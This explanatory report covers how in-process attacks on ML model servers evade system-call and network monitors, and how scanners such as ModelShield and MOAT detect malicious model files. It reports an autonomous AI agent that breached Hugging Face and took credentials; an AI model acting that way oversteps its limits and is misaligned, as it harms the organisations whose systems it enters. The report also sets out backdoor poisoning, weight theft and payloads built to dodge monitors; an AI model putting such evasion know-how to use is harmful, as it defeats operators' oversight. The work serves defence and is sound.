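# Detecting in-process attacks on machine learning serving infrastructure

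## What is a serving process, and what can be seen of it from outside?

Machine learning serving infrastructure is the software and hardware that runs trained models and answers requests for their output. When someone types a question into a chatbot, or a bank's software requests a fraud score for a payment, the request goes to a server where a running program, called the serving process, already has a model loaded in memory. The serving process runs the model on the input and sends back the result. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that combines them with an input.

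Security teams usually monitor a serving process from outside, recording its system calls and which machines it exchanges data with. This works against an intruder who starts a command shell or sends files to an unknown address. Other attackers do all their harm within the process's normal work. They copy a model by sending it ordinary queries, change its weights in memory, or hide stolen data in its responses. An outside monitor could record little of this, because an ordinary request leaves little for it to record.

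### Processes, the kernel and two kinds of monitor

A process is a running program, along with the memory that the operating system has given it. It can compute freely within that memory, but it has to go through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, to reach the disk, the network card or another program's memory. Each such request is a system call. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel", and adds that programs generally use wrapper functions in a library to make these calls. For example, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a new program, and `connect` opens a network connection. A process needs no system call to multiply two numbers or overwrite a value in its own memory.

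Since a program needs the kernel for most of what it does to the rest of the machine, the system-call boundary is a natural place for a monitor. An older method, ptrace, uses the kernel's debugging interface to stop the program at every call. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) notes that ptrace is precise but slow, because the machine keeps switching between the program and the monitor. eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe, has less overhead. These programs run at hooks, which include system calls, function entry and exit, and network events, according to the eBPF documentation. eBPF is widely used, and *eBeeMetrics* (Ibnath, Rezvani and Wong, 2026) reports that each Facebook server runs 40 eBPF programs. Both methods produce a trace, for example an ordered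 list of system calls with their times and arguments.

Network flow monitoring works one level further out, recording each connection's two addresses, ports, start and end times, and number of bytes in each direction, usually without the content. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a cluster of language-model servers monitored with two eBPF-based tools of this general kind, Cilium for the network and DeepFlow for following a request from one component to the next, without changes to the application's code. The tools were used to locate faults, but a security team would collect much the same data.

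### The path of one request

The term "serving process" covers the whole group of processes that together serve a model, and there are often several. In vLLM, an open-source server for language models, an API server process handles web traffic, an engine core process decides which requests to run when, and each graphics processor (GPU) has its own worker process. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists six processes for a machine with four GPUs and seventeen for one eight-GPU configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, its serving system Dynamo also puts a frontend before separate workers.

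A serving process generates a lot of system activity at start-up, when it opens and reads files, loads libraries and sets up the GPU in order to load a model. Ali and Case (2026) built a scanner for malicious model files. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, they note that one call to the loading function of PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, can produce thousands of system calls, and that nothing at the kernel level distinguishes the calls caused by the model file from those caused by the framework. Most of this activity stops once the weights are in memory.

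Ibnath and colleagues traced how Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, handles ordinary web requests. When a request arrives, the server calls `accept4` to take the connection, and the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the connection. The server reads the request with `recvfrom` or `readv`, writes the answer with `writev` or `sendto`, and releases the descriptor with `close`. In one excerpt from their trace, `accept4` returns descriptor 63 and `close` releases it about 65 milliseconds later. The excerpt shows five calls between those two, and only one of them, a `writev`, concerns descriptor 63. The tracer recorded only selected calls, so the process may have made others. A flow monitor would have recorded one connection and its byte counts.

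A connection does not always carry just one request. Clients may keep a connection open and send many requests over it. With gRPC, a protocol common between servers, many requests can share one connection at the same time, interleaved in a binary format. Triton works this way under gRPC, so Ibnath and colleagues could not separate individual requests by their socket calls. They had to attach eBPF probes to gRPC library functions inside the server program, which eBPF permits but which goes beyond watching the kernel boundary.

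Next the API server parses the request's text and converts it into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model operates. This is computation on memory the process already owns. It may trigger incidental system calls, when the process needs more memory or one thread has to wake another, but these carry no information about the content of the text. In vLLM, the API server then passes the request to the engine core over a socket, a channel for exchanging messages. This requires system calls, which look much the same from one request to the next. The engine core chooses which requests to run together in a step that takes place in its memory, with no system call of its own.

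The process then runs the model, which on NVIDIA hardware can happen without any system calls. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) worked out the mechanism in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. Part of NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside the serving process. It writes the GPU's commands into a memory buffer and adds the buffer's address and length to a queue. Then it "rings the doorbell" by writing a short identifier to a GPU register that the kernel mapped into the process's memory at start-up. The processor handles this as an ordinary memory write, without involving the kernel. The GPU fetches and runs the commands, then writes a predetermined value to a predetermined memory address when it has finished. Only privileged steps, such as setting up the memory mapping, go through system calls.

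To capture these commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel part of the driver so that a hardware watchpoint paused the process each time it wrote to the doorbell register. A standard system-call monitor does not intercept these writes.

*Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) reports low overhead for an image generator running inside gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts a program's system calls, and attributes this to most traffic to and from the GPU going through shared memory. gVisor's *GPU Support* page explains that the GPU-related calls that do reach the kernel are `ioctl` calls, which are general-purpose calls for sending commands to a device, on a few NVIDIA device files. The calls a monitor can record depend on the driver. Metzger and colleagues (2025) show that applications using the open-source Mesa graphics stack reach the kernel's GPU subsystem through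 `ioctl` calls, so a monitor there would record that work went to the GPU but little about what the work computed.

Matrix operations on an ordinary processor make no system calls either. Digregorio and colleagues ran models on one and traced every system call. The tracing overhead depended little on the model's size, because a bigger model does more arithmetic but makes no more requests to the kernel. Their lists of what a framework legitimately does to its host, while loading a model or while running one, had between 4 and 21 entries, such as reading the model's folder or asking for the time. Engineers record GPU activity with the hardware makers' own tools. *LatencyPrism* (2026), a system for diagnosing slow language-model servers, uses eBPF for processor scheduling, network traffic and system calls, and a separate NVIDIA or AMD interface for the GPU.

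Finally, the process converts the output tokens back into text and sends it. The process often sends a chatbot's answer in many small pieces as the model produces it, so the trace may show a series of writes, and the flow record may show bytes sent slowly. An eBPF program can copy the bytes, and can read them if the process has not encrypted them first. The copy contains the answer but doesn't show how the process computed it, and an altered model's answer goes out through the same calls as an unaltered model's.

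### In-process attacks

An in-process attack carries out all its harmful steps within the code and memory of the serving process, with no unusual request to the operating system or the network. This is a working definition, and the field has no settled name for these attacks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them under several headings, including model theft, live model poisoning and data leakage. Every attack on a server involves some system calls, if only to receive a request and send an answer, so "unusual" here means that the calls differ from those that legitimate work produces.

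In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an intruder with administrator rights on the server uses debugging tools to alter a running model's settings in memory, so that it favours a tool that leaks data. The debugger has to ask the kernel for access to another process's memory, and a monitor can flag that system call. Code already loaded into the serving process could make the same change with a plain memory write, without a system call. Only this second version is an in-process attack, although the damage to the model is the same. A model file that opens a command shell for a remote attacker also falls outside the definition, even if its code runs inside the serving process, because starting a shell requires system calls that stand out.

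In-process attacks can come through the server's interface or from inside the process. In an interface attack, an outsider with an account, or just a web browser, sends requests that the server is built to accept. The process runs the right code on the right weights, and the harm lies in the pattern or purpose of the requests. In an attack from inside, hostile code or altered data is already in the process. The code might have arrived in a runtime extension, which is third-party software that the machine learning runtime loads into its own process. It can then change weights, or encode stolen data in the wording of answers the server would have sent anyway. Defenders can find evidence of an interface attack in the process's own query log, which is trustworthy in that case. An attacker inside the process may be able to falsify the log, so defenders can't rely on it to detect attacks from inside.

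Model extraction is easily confused with distillation and weight exfiltration. Extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, and it is called distillation when the attacker trains a new "student" model on those answers. Weight exfiltration means smuggling out the actual parameters. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that keeping a model behind an interface protects its weights but does not rule out extraction. Extraction also requires moving much less data. Zhang and colleagues imagine an adversary who clones a legal-advice service with about 50,000 crafted queries; at a few kilobytes per answer, that comes to a few hundred megabytes at most. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up roughly 810 gigabytes, according to vLLM's documentation. Extraction produces only an imitation of uncertain quality,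 so a thief who wants the original must move far more data or settle for part of it. Uploading the weight file directly to an outside server is also exfiltration, but it is not an in-process attack.

The other pair distinguishes attacks made before deployment from those made after it. Poisoning is the corruption of a model's behaviour through its training data, its weights or the stored data it draws on. Before deployment, an attacker can plant examples in the training data that create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The serving process then loads the bad model and runs it as designed. The poisoning itself happened elsewhere and may have happened months earlier, so only its effects occur in the process. Tampering after deployment changes a model that was sound when it went into service. The attacker may overwrite weights in memory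 or add false documents to a store that the model uses. Some of these attacks need no access to the server. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that learns from user ratings, and a network of fake accounts that teaches it to prefer a fraudulent airline booker. This is poisoning through the interface, so an attack's direction and type do not always correspond.

A defender who suspects tampering after deployment can compare the model in service with a known good copy. If the model was poisoned during training, there may be no good copy.

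### Detection rate and false-positive rate

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. When attacks are rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can matter more than a large change in the detection rate. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customer accounts are copying its model, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 9 of the 10 copyists and about 100 of the 9,990 honest accounts, so about one in twelve alerts is genuine. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly half the alerts would be genuine.

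Both rates also depend on what counts as a case, which can be a request, an account, a model file or an hour of traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* points out that researchers have commonly tested extraction detectors on whole accounts, each entirely honest or entirely hostile, whereas a provider may face stretches of traffic that mix the two. A detector that catches 90% of hostile accounts in such tests may not catch 90% of attacks in mixed traffic. Similarly, a false-positive rate of 1% per request would give a busy service an unmanageable number of alarms, while the same rate per account would not.

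## How do attackers get inside a serving process, and has it happened?

Attackers can get hostile code or altered data into a serving process through a model file, a package or extension that the process loads, a flaw in the serving software, or stolen access to the server or the store it fetches models from. Most of the published cases from 2026 are flaws that researchers reported, and a few are confirmed attacks. Each confirmed attack did something that an outside monitor could record, which is largely why it was discovered.

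### Model files that run code

Some models come with their own Python files because the serving software doesn't support their design. Loading such a model runs its author's code inside the serving process, with access to everything the process can reach. vLLM therefore has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that lets operators refuse code from a model's repository.

In January 2026 vLLM's maintainers disclosed that the server loaded certain code modules from a model's repository at start-up regardless of this setting. Their advisory is republished in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026). An attacker who could influence the repository could run code on the server. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, the code ran before the server handled any request, and version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

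The same weakness recurred in other parts of the program. Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-0798* describes two model implementations that, before version 0.18.0, switched the setting on even when the operator had explicitly switched it off. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes an inadequate check that, before version 0.22.0, let an attacker run code on a server by publishing a malicious model.

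An outside monitor has little to notice when an attacker enters this way. The server fetches and opens a model, as it does at every start, and Ali and Case found that the file's system calls blend in with the framework's. What the monitor can detect later depends on whether the attacker's code starts a shell or only changes memory.

Hostile code can also run after the model has loaded. In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a case involving SGLang, another open-source server for language models. Model files in the common GGUF format can include a chat template, which is text that specifies how to format a conversation for the model. SGLang filled in these templates with a tool that could also execute Python code, and it ran the tool without a sandbox. Code hidden in a template would run only when a request reached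 the server's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance. A monitor that watched closely only during loading would have missed it. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

### Packages and runtime extensions

Serving software is largely written in Python and depends on many third-party packages, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Imported code runs inside the process and can read and change its memory. An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can therefore get code into every system that installs the next version.

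This happened on 24 March 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that passes requests to models from many providers. LiteLLM typically runs in front of a serving process and holds no model itself, but a package that a serving process imports could be compromised in the same way.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran whenever the project built a release. The project had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the build picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the passwords for publishing releases as ordinary variables, so the compromised scanner could read them.

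The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first, 1.82.7, to 10:39 UTC. It had malicious code in the gateway program itself. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with an extra file that Python runs every time it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public analysis, reports that the code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Where the code found access to Kubernetes, the software that manages many server clusters, it read the cluster's secrets and tried to install a permanent backdoor on every machine.

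The attackers made a mistake that exposed the attack. The file that ran at every Python start launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on. At 10:58 an engineer's laptop at FutureSearch, an AI research company, automatically downloaded the new version of LiteLLM because a plug-in for the code editor Cursor depended on the package without pinning its version. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer recalls the machine stuttering, with the processor at 100% and about 11,000 processes running. According to FutureSearch's timeline, a forced restart at 11:09 interrupted the installation of the backdoor.

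The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude at first attributed the suspicious commands to its own normal activity, but further questioning led the engineer to the package in the laptop's download cache. The engineer reported it to PyPI and LiteLLM. Trend Micro describes production systems running LiteLLM that also failed that day, with runaway processes and exhausted memory. The FutureSearch engineer agrees with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

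Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and because the shorter figure would leave only ten minutes between the laptop's restart and the quarantine. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin the version and took the latest.

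The entry looked normal on the victims' machines because downloading a new version of a trusted package from PyPI is routine. The one discrepancy was on GitHub, where the project had no release matching 1.82.8. The later activity was easy to record from outside the serving process because it included new processes, reads of key files, and connections to an unfamiliar domain. By this report's definition it was not an in-process attack, although the attackers had code where it could have carried one out. Code that only altered the answers passing through the gateway would have needed none of those steps.

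A second case followed in May 2026, when a campaign that compromised more than 170 other packages also published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a package from the French AI company Mistral for calling its models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the campaign, the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package. Programs routinely import packages at start-up, so this method of entry would not have stood out either.

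Runtime extensions arrive in the same way, but for speed they work directly on the memory that holds the model's weights. Machine learning runtimes have to work with chips from many manufacturers, so they let outside developers supply optimizers, custom operators and hardware backends. Package signing can confirm who published an extension, but not what it does to the weights once loaded. The example here comes from a laboratory. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension that opens no connections and starts no programs, to avoid giving outside monitors anything to detect.

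### Flaws in the serving software

A serving program parses complicated input from untrusted sources, including images, video and sometimes whole model files. A mistake in the parsing code can let the sender read the process's memory or run code in it. Some servers also offer administrative functions, such as replacing the weights, on the same interface as ordinary requests. If an access check is missing, anyone who can reach the server can use those functions.

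vLLM had a flaw of the first kind. Its maintainers' advisory of February 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), warns that a request containing a link to a malicious video could run commands on a server hosting a video model. A default installation asked for no password. The server has to fetch the video, so a flow monitor would record a connection at the moment of entry, but a server that accepts video links makes such connections all day. Commands run afterwards would appear as new processes, unless the attacker kept to the hijacked process's own memory.

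An access-control flaw in NVIDIA's Triton, disclosed in May 2026, let attackers bypass authentication. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists code execution and data tampering among the possible results. NVIDIA's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), covers every Linux version before 26.03. The break-in could look like an ordinary network request, and the later signs would again depend on the attacker's aims. In September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned of further Triton vulnerabilities in versions up to 26.06.

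Two flaws in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, come closer to an in-process attack. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the first, in which the server used the size given in an uploaded model file without checking it. A false size made the server read past the end of the file's data into other parts of the server's memory, which can hold any data it has recently handled, and save the result as part of a new model. This step needs no unusual system call. To get the data out, however, the attacker would use Ollama's own function for uploading models, which opens a connection to the attacker's server. A flow monitor could record that connection, and an operator who never publishes models would have reason to suspect it.

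When CERT/CC published the flaw in April, it had been unable to reach Ollama's developers, and no patch was available. A similar memory leak became public in May, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), written by the leak's discoverers, reports about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet.

In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that a remote attacker could steal an entire model from an SGLang server that had no access keys configured. The attacker could start a weight broadcast, which large deployments use to copy weights from one machine to others, and receive all the weights. The notice described six flaws, including this one, and none had been patched at the time. The attacker would be using one of the server's own functions, but the theft would produce a very large transfer to an unfamiliar address, which ordinary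 network monitoring should catch.

The reports above describe what an attacker could do, but there is also a record of someone trying to attack LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its image loader would fetch any web address in a request, including addresses on the private network behind the server, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt on a honeypot, a decoy server set up to be attacked, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. In eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to probe databases and a cloud credential service on the internal network, without needing to put any code into the serving process. The first request could have passed for an ordinary one with an image link, but a burst of connections from a model server to internal databases is easy to see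 from outside the process.

### Stolen access to hosts and model stores

An attacker with an administrator's credentials does not need a flaw in the serving software. Zhang and colleagues list three ways such an attacker could corrupt a live model: through the system that delivers model updates, the environment in which the model runs, or the registry from which servers fetch approved models. An altered model in the registry would reach the serving process through a normal download. Zhang and colleagues also list insiders and badly configured storage as routes to stealing a model.

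Hugging Face, which runs the largest public store of models, was breached in July 2026. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) reports that the intrusion began in a data-processing system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent system that reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. OpenAI attributed the breach to one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

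Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, so the attacker got near this route but is not known to have delivered a poisoned model to anyone's server. The company's statement, quoted by Security Magazine, mentions many thousands of separate later actions, directed through control channels on public internet services. Host and network monitors can record both the actions and the control traffic. An intruder who used one stolen credential to replace one model file would have left much less evidence.

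### Why few silent cases are on record

The confirmed attacks were discovered because of what the attackers did after getting in. LiteLLM's attackers crashed their victims' machines, LMDeploy's attacker scanned a network that belonged to a decoy, and the intruder at Hugging Face took thousands of actions. An attack that did none of these things would be much less likely to appear in an incident report, so the small number of reported silent attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

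As a hypothetical example, suppose there were 20 conspicuous attacks and 100 silent ones in a year, and that investigators had a 50% chance of finding each conspicuous attack and a 1% chance of finding each silent one. They would find about 10 of the conspicuous attacks, and the chance that they would find none of the silent ones is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A record of ten conspicuous attacks and no silent ones could easily come from a year in which most attacks were silent.

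Vulnerability advisories do not correct for this. They show that a route exists, but researchers usually find the flaws by examining the software rather than by observing attacks. A report of "no known attacks" may also mean only that nobody could detect them. heise online's *AI Tools* reported no indications of attacks exploiting an earlier set of Triton flaws, but added that it was unclear how administrators could recognise a machine that had already been attacked.

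The conspicuous part of an attack may be only its last stage. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) concludes that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed during a collection run that lasted about five days, before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. This is one security vendor's reconstruction, so it needs some caution. Dholakia and Jaff found no sign of compromise in LiteLLM's previous 20 releases, so any earlier exposure must have come by another route, perhaps through Trivy.

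The bias is also not evidence that silent attacks are common. Many criminals probably have no reason to alter a model in memory, because it takes knowledge of the particular system and may earn nothing for months, whereas stolen passwords are quick to use or sell. The attackers with the most to gain from staying hidden, such as a competitor or a government that wants lasting influence over a model, are also the least likely to make the kind of mistake that exposed the LiteLLM attack.

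## Which attacks do system-call and network monitors catch?

System-call and network monitors catch attacks that do something visible outside the serving process, such as starting a shell, stealing a password file or connecting to an attacker's server. The best detectors recognise these actions reliably and raise few false alarms. However, most of the evidence comes from scanning model files before use, and very little comes from live model servers.

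Three research systems look for malicious models by running a suspect model in a controlled environment and recording its system calls. They are ModelShield, by Ali and Case; MOAT, by Digregorio and colleagues; and DynaHug, by Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, from *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (2026). The systems differ in how they separate the model's calls from the framework's and in which calls they treat as suspicious.

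### Separating the model's calls from the framework's

A framework makes thousands of system calls while loading a model, and some of them look alarming. Digregorio and colleagues describe an earlier detector that treated any loading-time call to `socket`, which creates an endpoint for network communication, as a sign of attack. The detector flagged a harmless model because loading it made Python import a library with a dependency that probed the machine's networking.

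ModelShield labels each system call with the model operation that caused it. It first identifies a model file's format from its metadata, extension and opening bytes, and chooses one of five prepared Python environments. It also generates a suitable input, such as a random image or a string of tokens, so that it can run the model as well as load it.

ModelShield then replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers. Each wrapper writes a label into a table that the kernel can read, filed under the number of the current thread (a strand of execution within a process), and then calls the original function. The label identifies the operation and whether the model is loading or running. Whenever that thread makes a system call, an eBPF program uses the thread's number to look up the label and adds it to the record of that call.

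Malicious code could lose the label by starting a new thread or process, so another eBPF program copies the parent's label to each child. Python also reuses pooled threads for unrelated tasks, so ModelShield relabels them for each task. Some records still arrive without a label, for example when a child makes a call before the copying has finished. ModelShield labels these records afterwards, using its own log of which process started which.

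The eBPF programs also save details that would otherwise be lost. A `read` call identifies its file only by a descriptor number, so the programs record the file path for each number. For network calls, they copy the remote address and port.

ModelShield caught a file disguised as a Qwen2 language model. The file was only 10.2 kB, though the model should have had about 300 MB of weights. It contained a command for a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line. The attack involved four processes, and the one that contacted the attacker was three steps removed from the one that loaded the model. Copying the labels let ModelShield still connect that process to the original loading call.

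MOAT keeps the framework's background activity out of the trace. Its control program first imports the libraries and sets up the hardware. It then sends itself a signal immediately before and after the loading or inference call, and the tracer checks only the system calls made between the two signals. MOAT does not separate the model's calls from the framework's in that interval, because an attacker can misuse the framework's own functions.

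DynaHug loads the model in a Docker container, an isolated and reproducible environment. It counts all the system calls made during loading, without any such separation.

### Deciding which calls are suspicious

ModelShield looks for known kinds of attack, using 195 patterns in eight classes. The largest class, with 83 patterns, covers the theft of sensitive information. Other classes include remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. Each pattern is an ordered list of steps. One pattern for stealing a login key is to open a private key file, read it, connect to an outside address, and send data over that connection.

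The classifier reads the trace once and tracks how many steps of each pattern it has matched. It reports an attack when all the steps of a pattern have appeared in order. Loading and inference have separate traces because the same sequence can be normal in one and suspicious in the other.

ModelShield requires related steps to share something, such as a file path or a network socket, because matching on order alone would produce false matches. For example, a program might read `/etc/hosts` to look up an address and later open an unrelated connection to download weights. ModelShield can also compare the number of bytes read from a file with the number sent, allowing for encodings that make data a third longer or twice as long. To detect ransomware, which repeats the same actions on many files, it looks for cycles of opening, reading and writing.

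Reading a sensitive file usually does not complete a pattern unless something harmful follows, because frameworks sometimes read such files for legitimate reasons. Exceptions include reading private login keys. Requiring a harmful later action reduces false alarms but lets through a model that reads a sensitive file and does nothing more during the scan.

MOAT lists what a model is expected to do and flags everything else. Its entries describe actions rather than bare system calls, so reading the model's own file and reading `/etc/passwd` count as different actions. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a separate list for each of five combinations of framework and phase, covering loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Together, the lists contain 27 different entries.

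They made the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst then checked whether an attacker could abuse each new entry. If an entry allowed access to a whole directory, for example, the analyst might replace it with entries for individual files. Checking one action took ten minutes to three hours, and they estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

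Such short lists work for models because models that run on the same framework make much the same requests to the operating system, whatever they were trained to do. The lists would not work for software in general, because programs such as text editors and web browsers legitimately do very different things.

MOAT can catch new attacks because it doesn't need a description of them in advance, but only if they do something that is not on its list of allowed actions. Its threat model covers attacks on the host machine and explicitly excludes attacks on the model's predictions, such as poisoning. MOAT is therefore not meant to detect a backdoored model that loads normally and gives wrong answers.

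DynaHug uses a one-class support vector machine, a statistical method that learns the region occupied by normal examples and flags anything outside it. Its inputs are which system calls occurred and how often. Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three tasks, such as text generation, using models with many "likes" on Hugging Face because they assumed popular models are less likely to be malicious. The text-generation classifier missed 339 of 2,025 malicious models when it used only which calls occurred, and 14 when it also used the counts.

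### Results on a shared test set

All three systems have results on a collection of files published with PickleBall, a tool that restricts what a model file can do while it loads. The files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program opens the file. Ali and Case tested seven tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. The table gives their results for six of the tools.

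| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runs the model and matches attack patterns | 47 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Loads the model and compares call counts with learned ones | 84 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Permits only the functions a library needs | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Inspects the file without running it | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Inspects the file without running it | 79 | 16 |
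| ModelScan | Inspects the file without running it | 75 | 16 |

ModelShield had no false positives but flagged only 56% of the malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without harming the host. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote files with names like `p0wn3d.txt` to unimportant locations. The other three compiled code without running it, opened a debugger, or rebuilt an array from data in memory.

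The test environment caused nine more misses. Five files needed Python packages that were missing, and ModelShield caught all five once the packages were installed, raising its total to 52. The other four were written for Windows. Four more files failed before doing anything because of programming errors or missing files, and one was mislabelled and contained no attack.

Whether the 23 harmless runs count as failures depends on what the scan is for. A file that prints a message is running its author's code on someone else's machine, and the author could replace the message with something worse, so the operator of a model hub would probably want to remove it. For a company that wants to know whether this file will damage its server, letting it through is a reasonable result. Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield together with scanners that inspect files without running them.

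The test produced no false positives in 252 files, but a true false-positive rate of 1.2% would still give that result about 5% of the time. At that rate, a hub with 100,000 new models would get about 1,200 false alarms.

Digregorio and colleagues tested MOAT on nearly the same files, with all the required packages installed. After excluding three Windows files and correcting the mislabelled one, they had 80 malicious files. They then reclassified 21 of these as harmless because they did nothing to the host; 18 only printed a message or did something similar. MOAT made no errors under the new labels. Without the reclassification, it missed 21 of the 80 files (26%), still with no false positives.

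None of those 21 files wrote to the disk, so MOAT evidently flagged the file-writing payloads that ModelShield missed. MOAT flags an unexpected write even in an unimportant location, whereas ModelShield flags a write only if it matches a known pattern.

DynaHug flagged every file, harmless or not. In Nambiar and colleagues' own tests, however, its text-generation classifier caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and flagged only 1 of 2,025 harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute the difference to the classifier's training on text-generation models, which led it to treat models for other tasks, or from other libraries, as abnormal.

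The change of environment may also have contributed. Nambiar and colleagues note that the recorded calls vary with the software environment and hardware, and their classifier depends heavily on the number of calls. In a later test, Ali and Case found that DynaHug gave every model the same confidence score, including a harmless PyTorch model. This would be expected if everything recorded on their machines was far from the training data. The result is good evidence that a trained DynaHug classifier does not transfer well, but weaker evidence about one retrained for the right task on the right machine.

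DynaHug's own tests were also easier than real use. The harmless test models came from the same hub as the training models, had the same task labels and ran in the same environment. Only 46 of the roughly 6,000 malicious models were real, and the rest were harmless models with payloads inserted. For feature extraction, which turns text or images into lists of numbers, DynaHug caught 1,994 of 2,000 artificial malicious models but only 13 of 17 real ones.

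### Disguised payloads and new exploits

File scanners often rely on lists of dangerous functions, so attackers look for dangerous functions that are not listed. Ali and Case collected 29 published ways of evading scanners. Fifteen replace a well-known dangerous function with a less familiar equivalent, ten hide the payload through compression or unusual file structures, and four misuse TensorFlow's own operations. ModelShield caught all 29. ModelScan caught seven of the function replacements and two of the hidden payloads, while ModelAudit caught fourteen and five, respectively.

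The first 25 variants all carried the same payload, which read a private login key. The test therefore shows that ModelShield still detects an attack after it is repackaged, but the test covers far fewer than 29 kinds of harmful behaviour.

Digregorio and colleagues tested MOAT on 31 proof-of-concept attacks. Four were the same TensorFlow attacks. Another 23 used eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, with the frameworks' protections turned off or old versions installed to recreate the conditions when each flaw first appeared. The attacks had four goals: planting code in a Python file, leaking a private file, revealing the victim's internet address, and gaining remote access by adding a login key. MOAT detected all 31, and the researchers did not change its lists after writing the attacks.

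The last four proofs of concept used a flaw, not yet public, that the researchers had found while developing MOAT. They noticed that harmless Keras models with a TFSMLayer component loaded a second model from a separate file. An attacker could use this to bypass safe mode, a Keras setting meant to block unsafe code. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it.

These are strong results against new ways of breaking in, but every attack then did something familiar with a file or the network.

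### How many malicious models are on public hubs?

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600, and none among the 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more in another 224,164 models, or about one in 2,100.

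Digregorio and colleagues scanned 77,974 model files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. MOAT flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. The two studies' rates are of the same order, but they are not directly comparable because one study counted models and the other counted files.

Most of these models probably did not target real victims. About three-quarters of the 41 have names containing "bypass" or "poc", short for "proof of concept", so they look like researchers' tests of the hub's scanners. Ali and Case classify only two as real malware. One, the false Qwen2 model, had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield caught it. The other collected information about the host and sent it to outside servers. The longer scan found two more. Hugging Face's own scanner had fully flagged only 6 of the 41 by the time of the scan.

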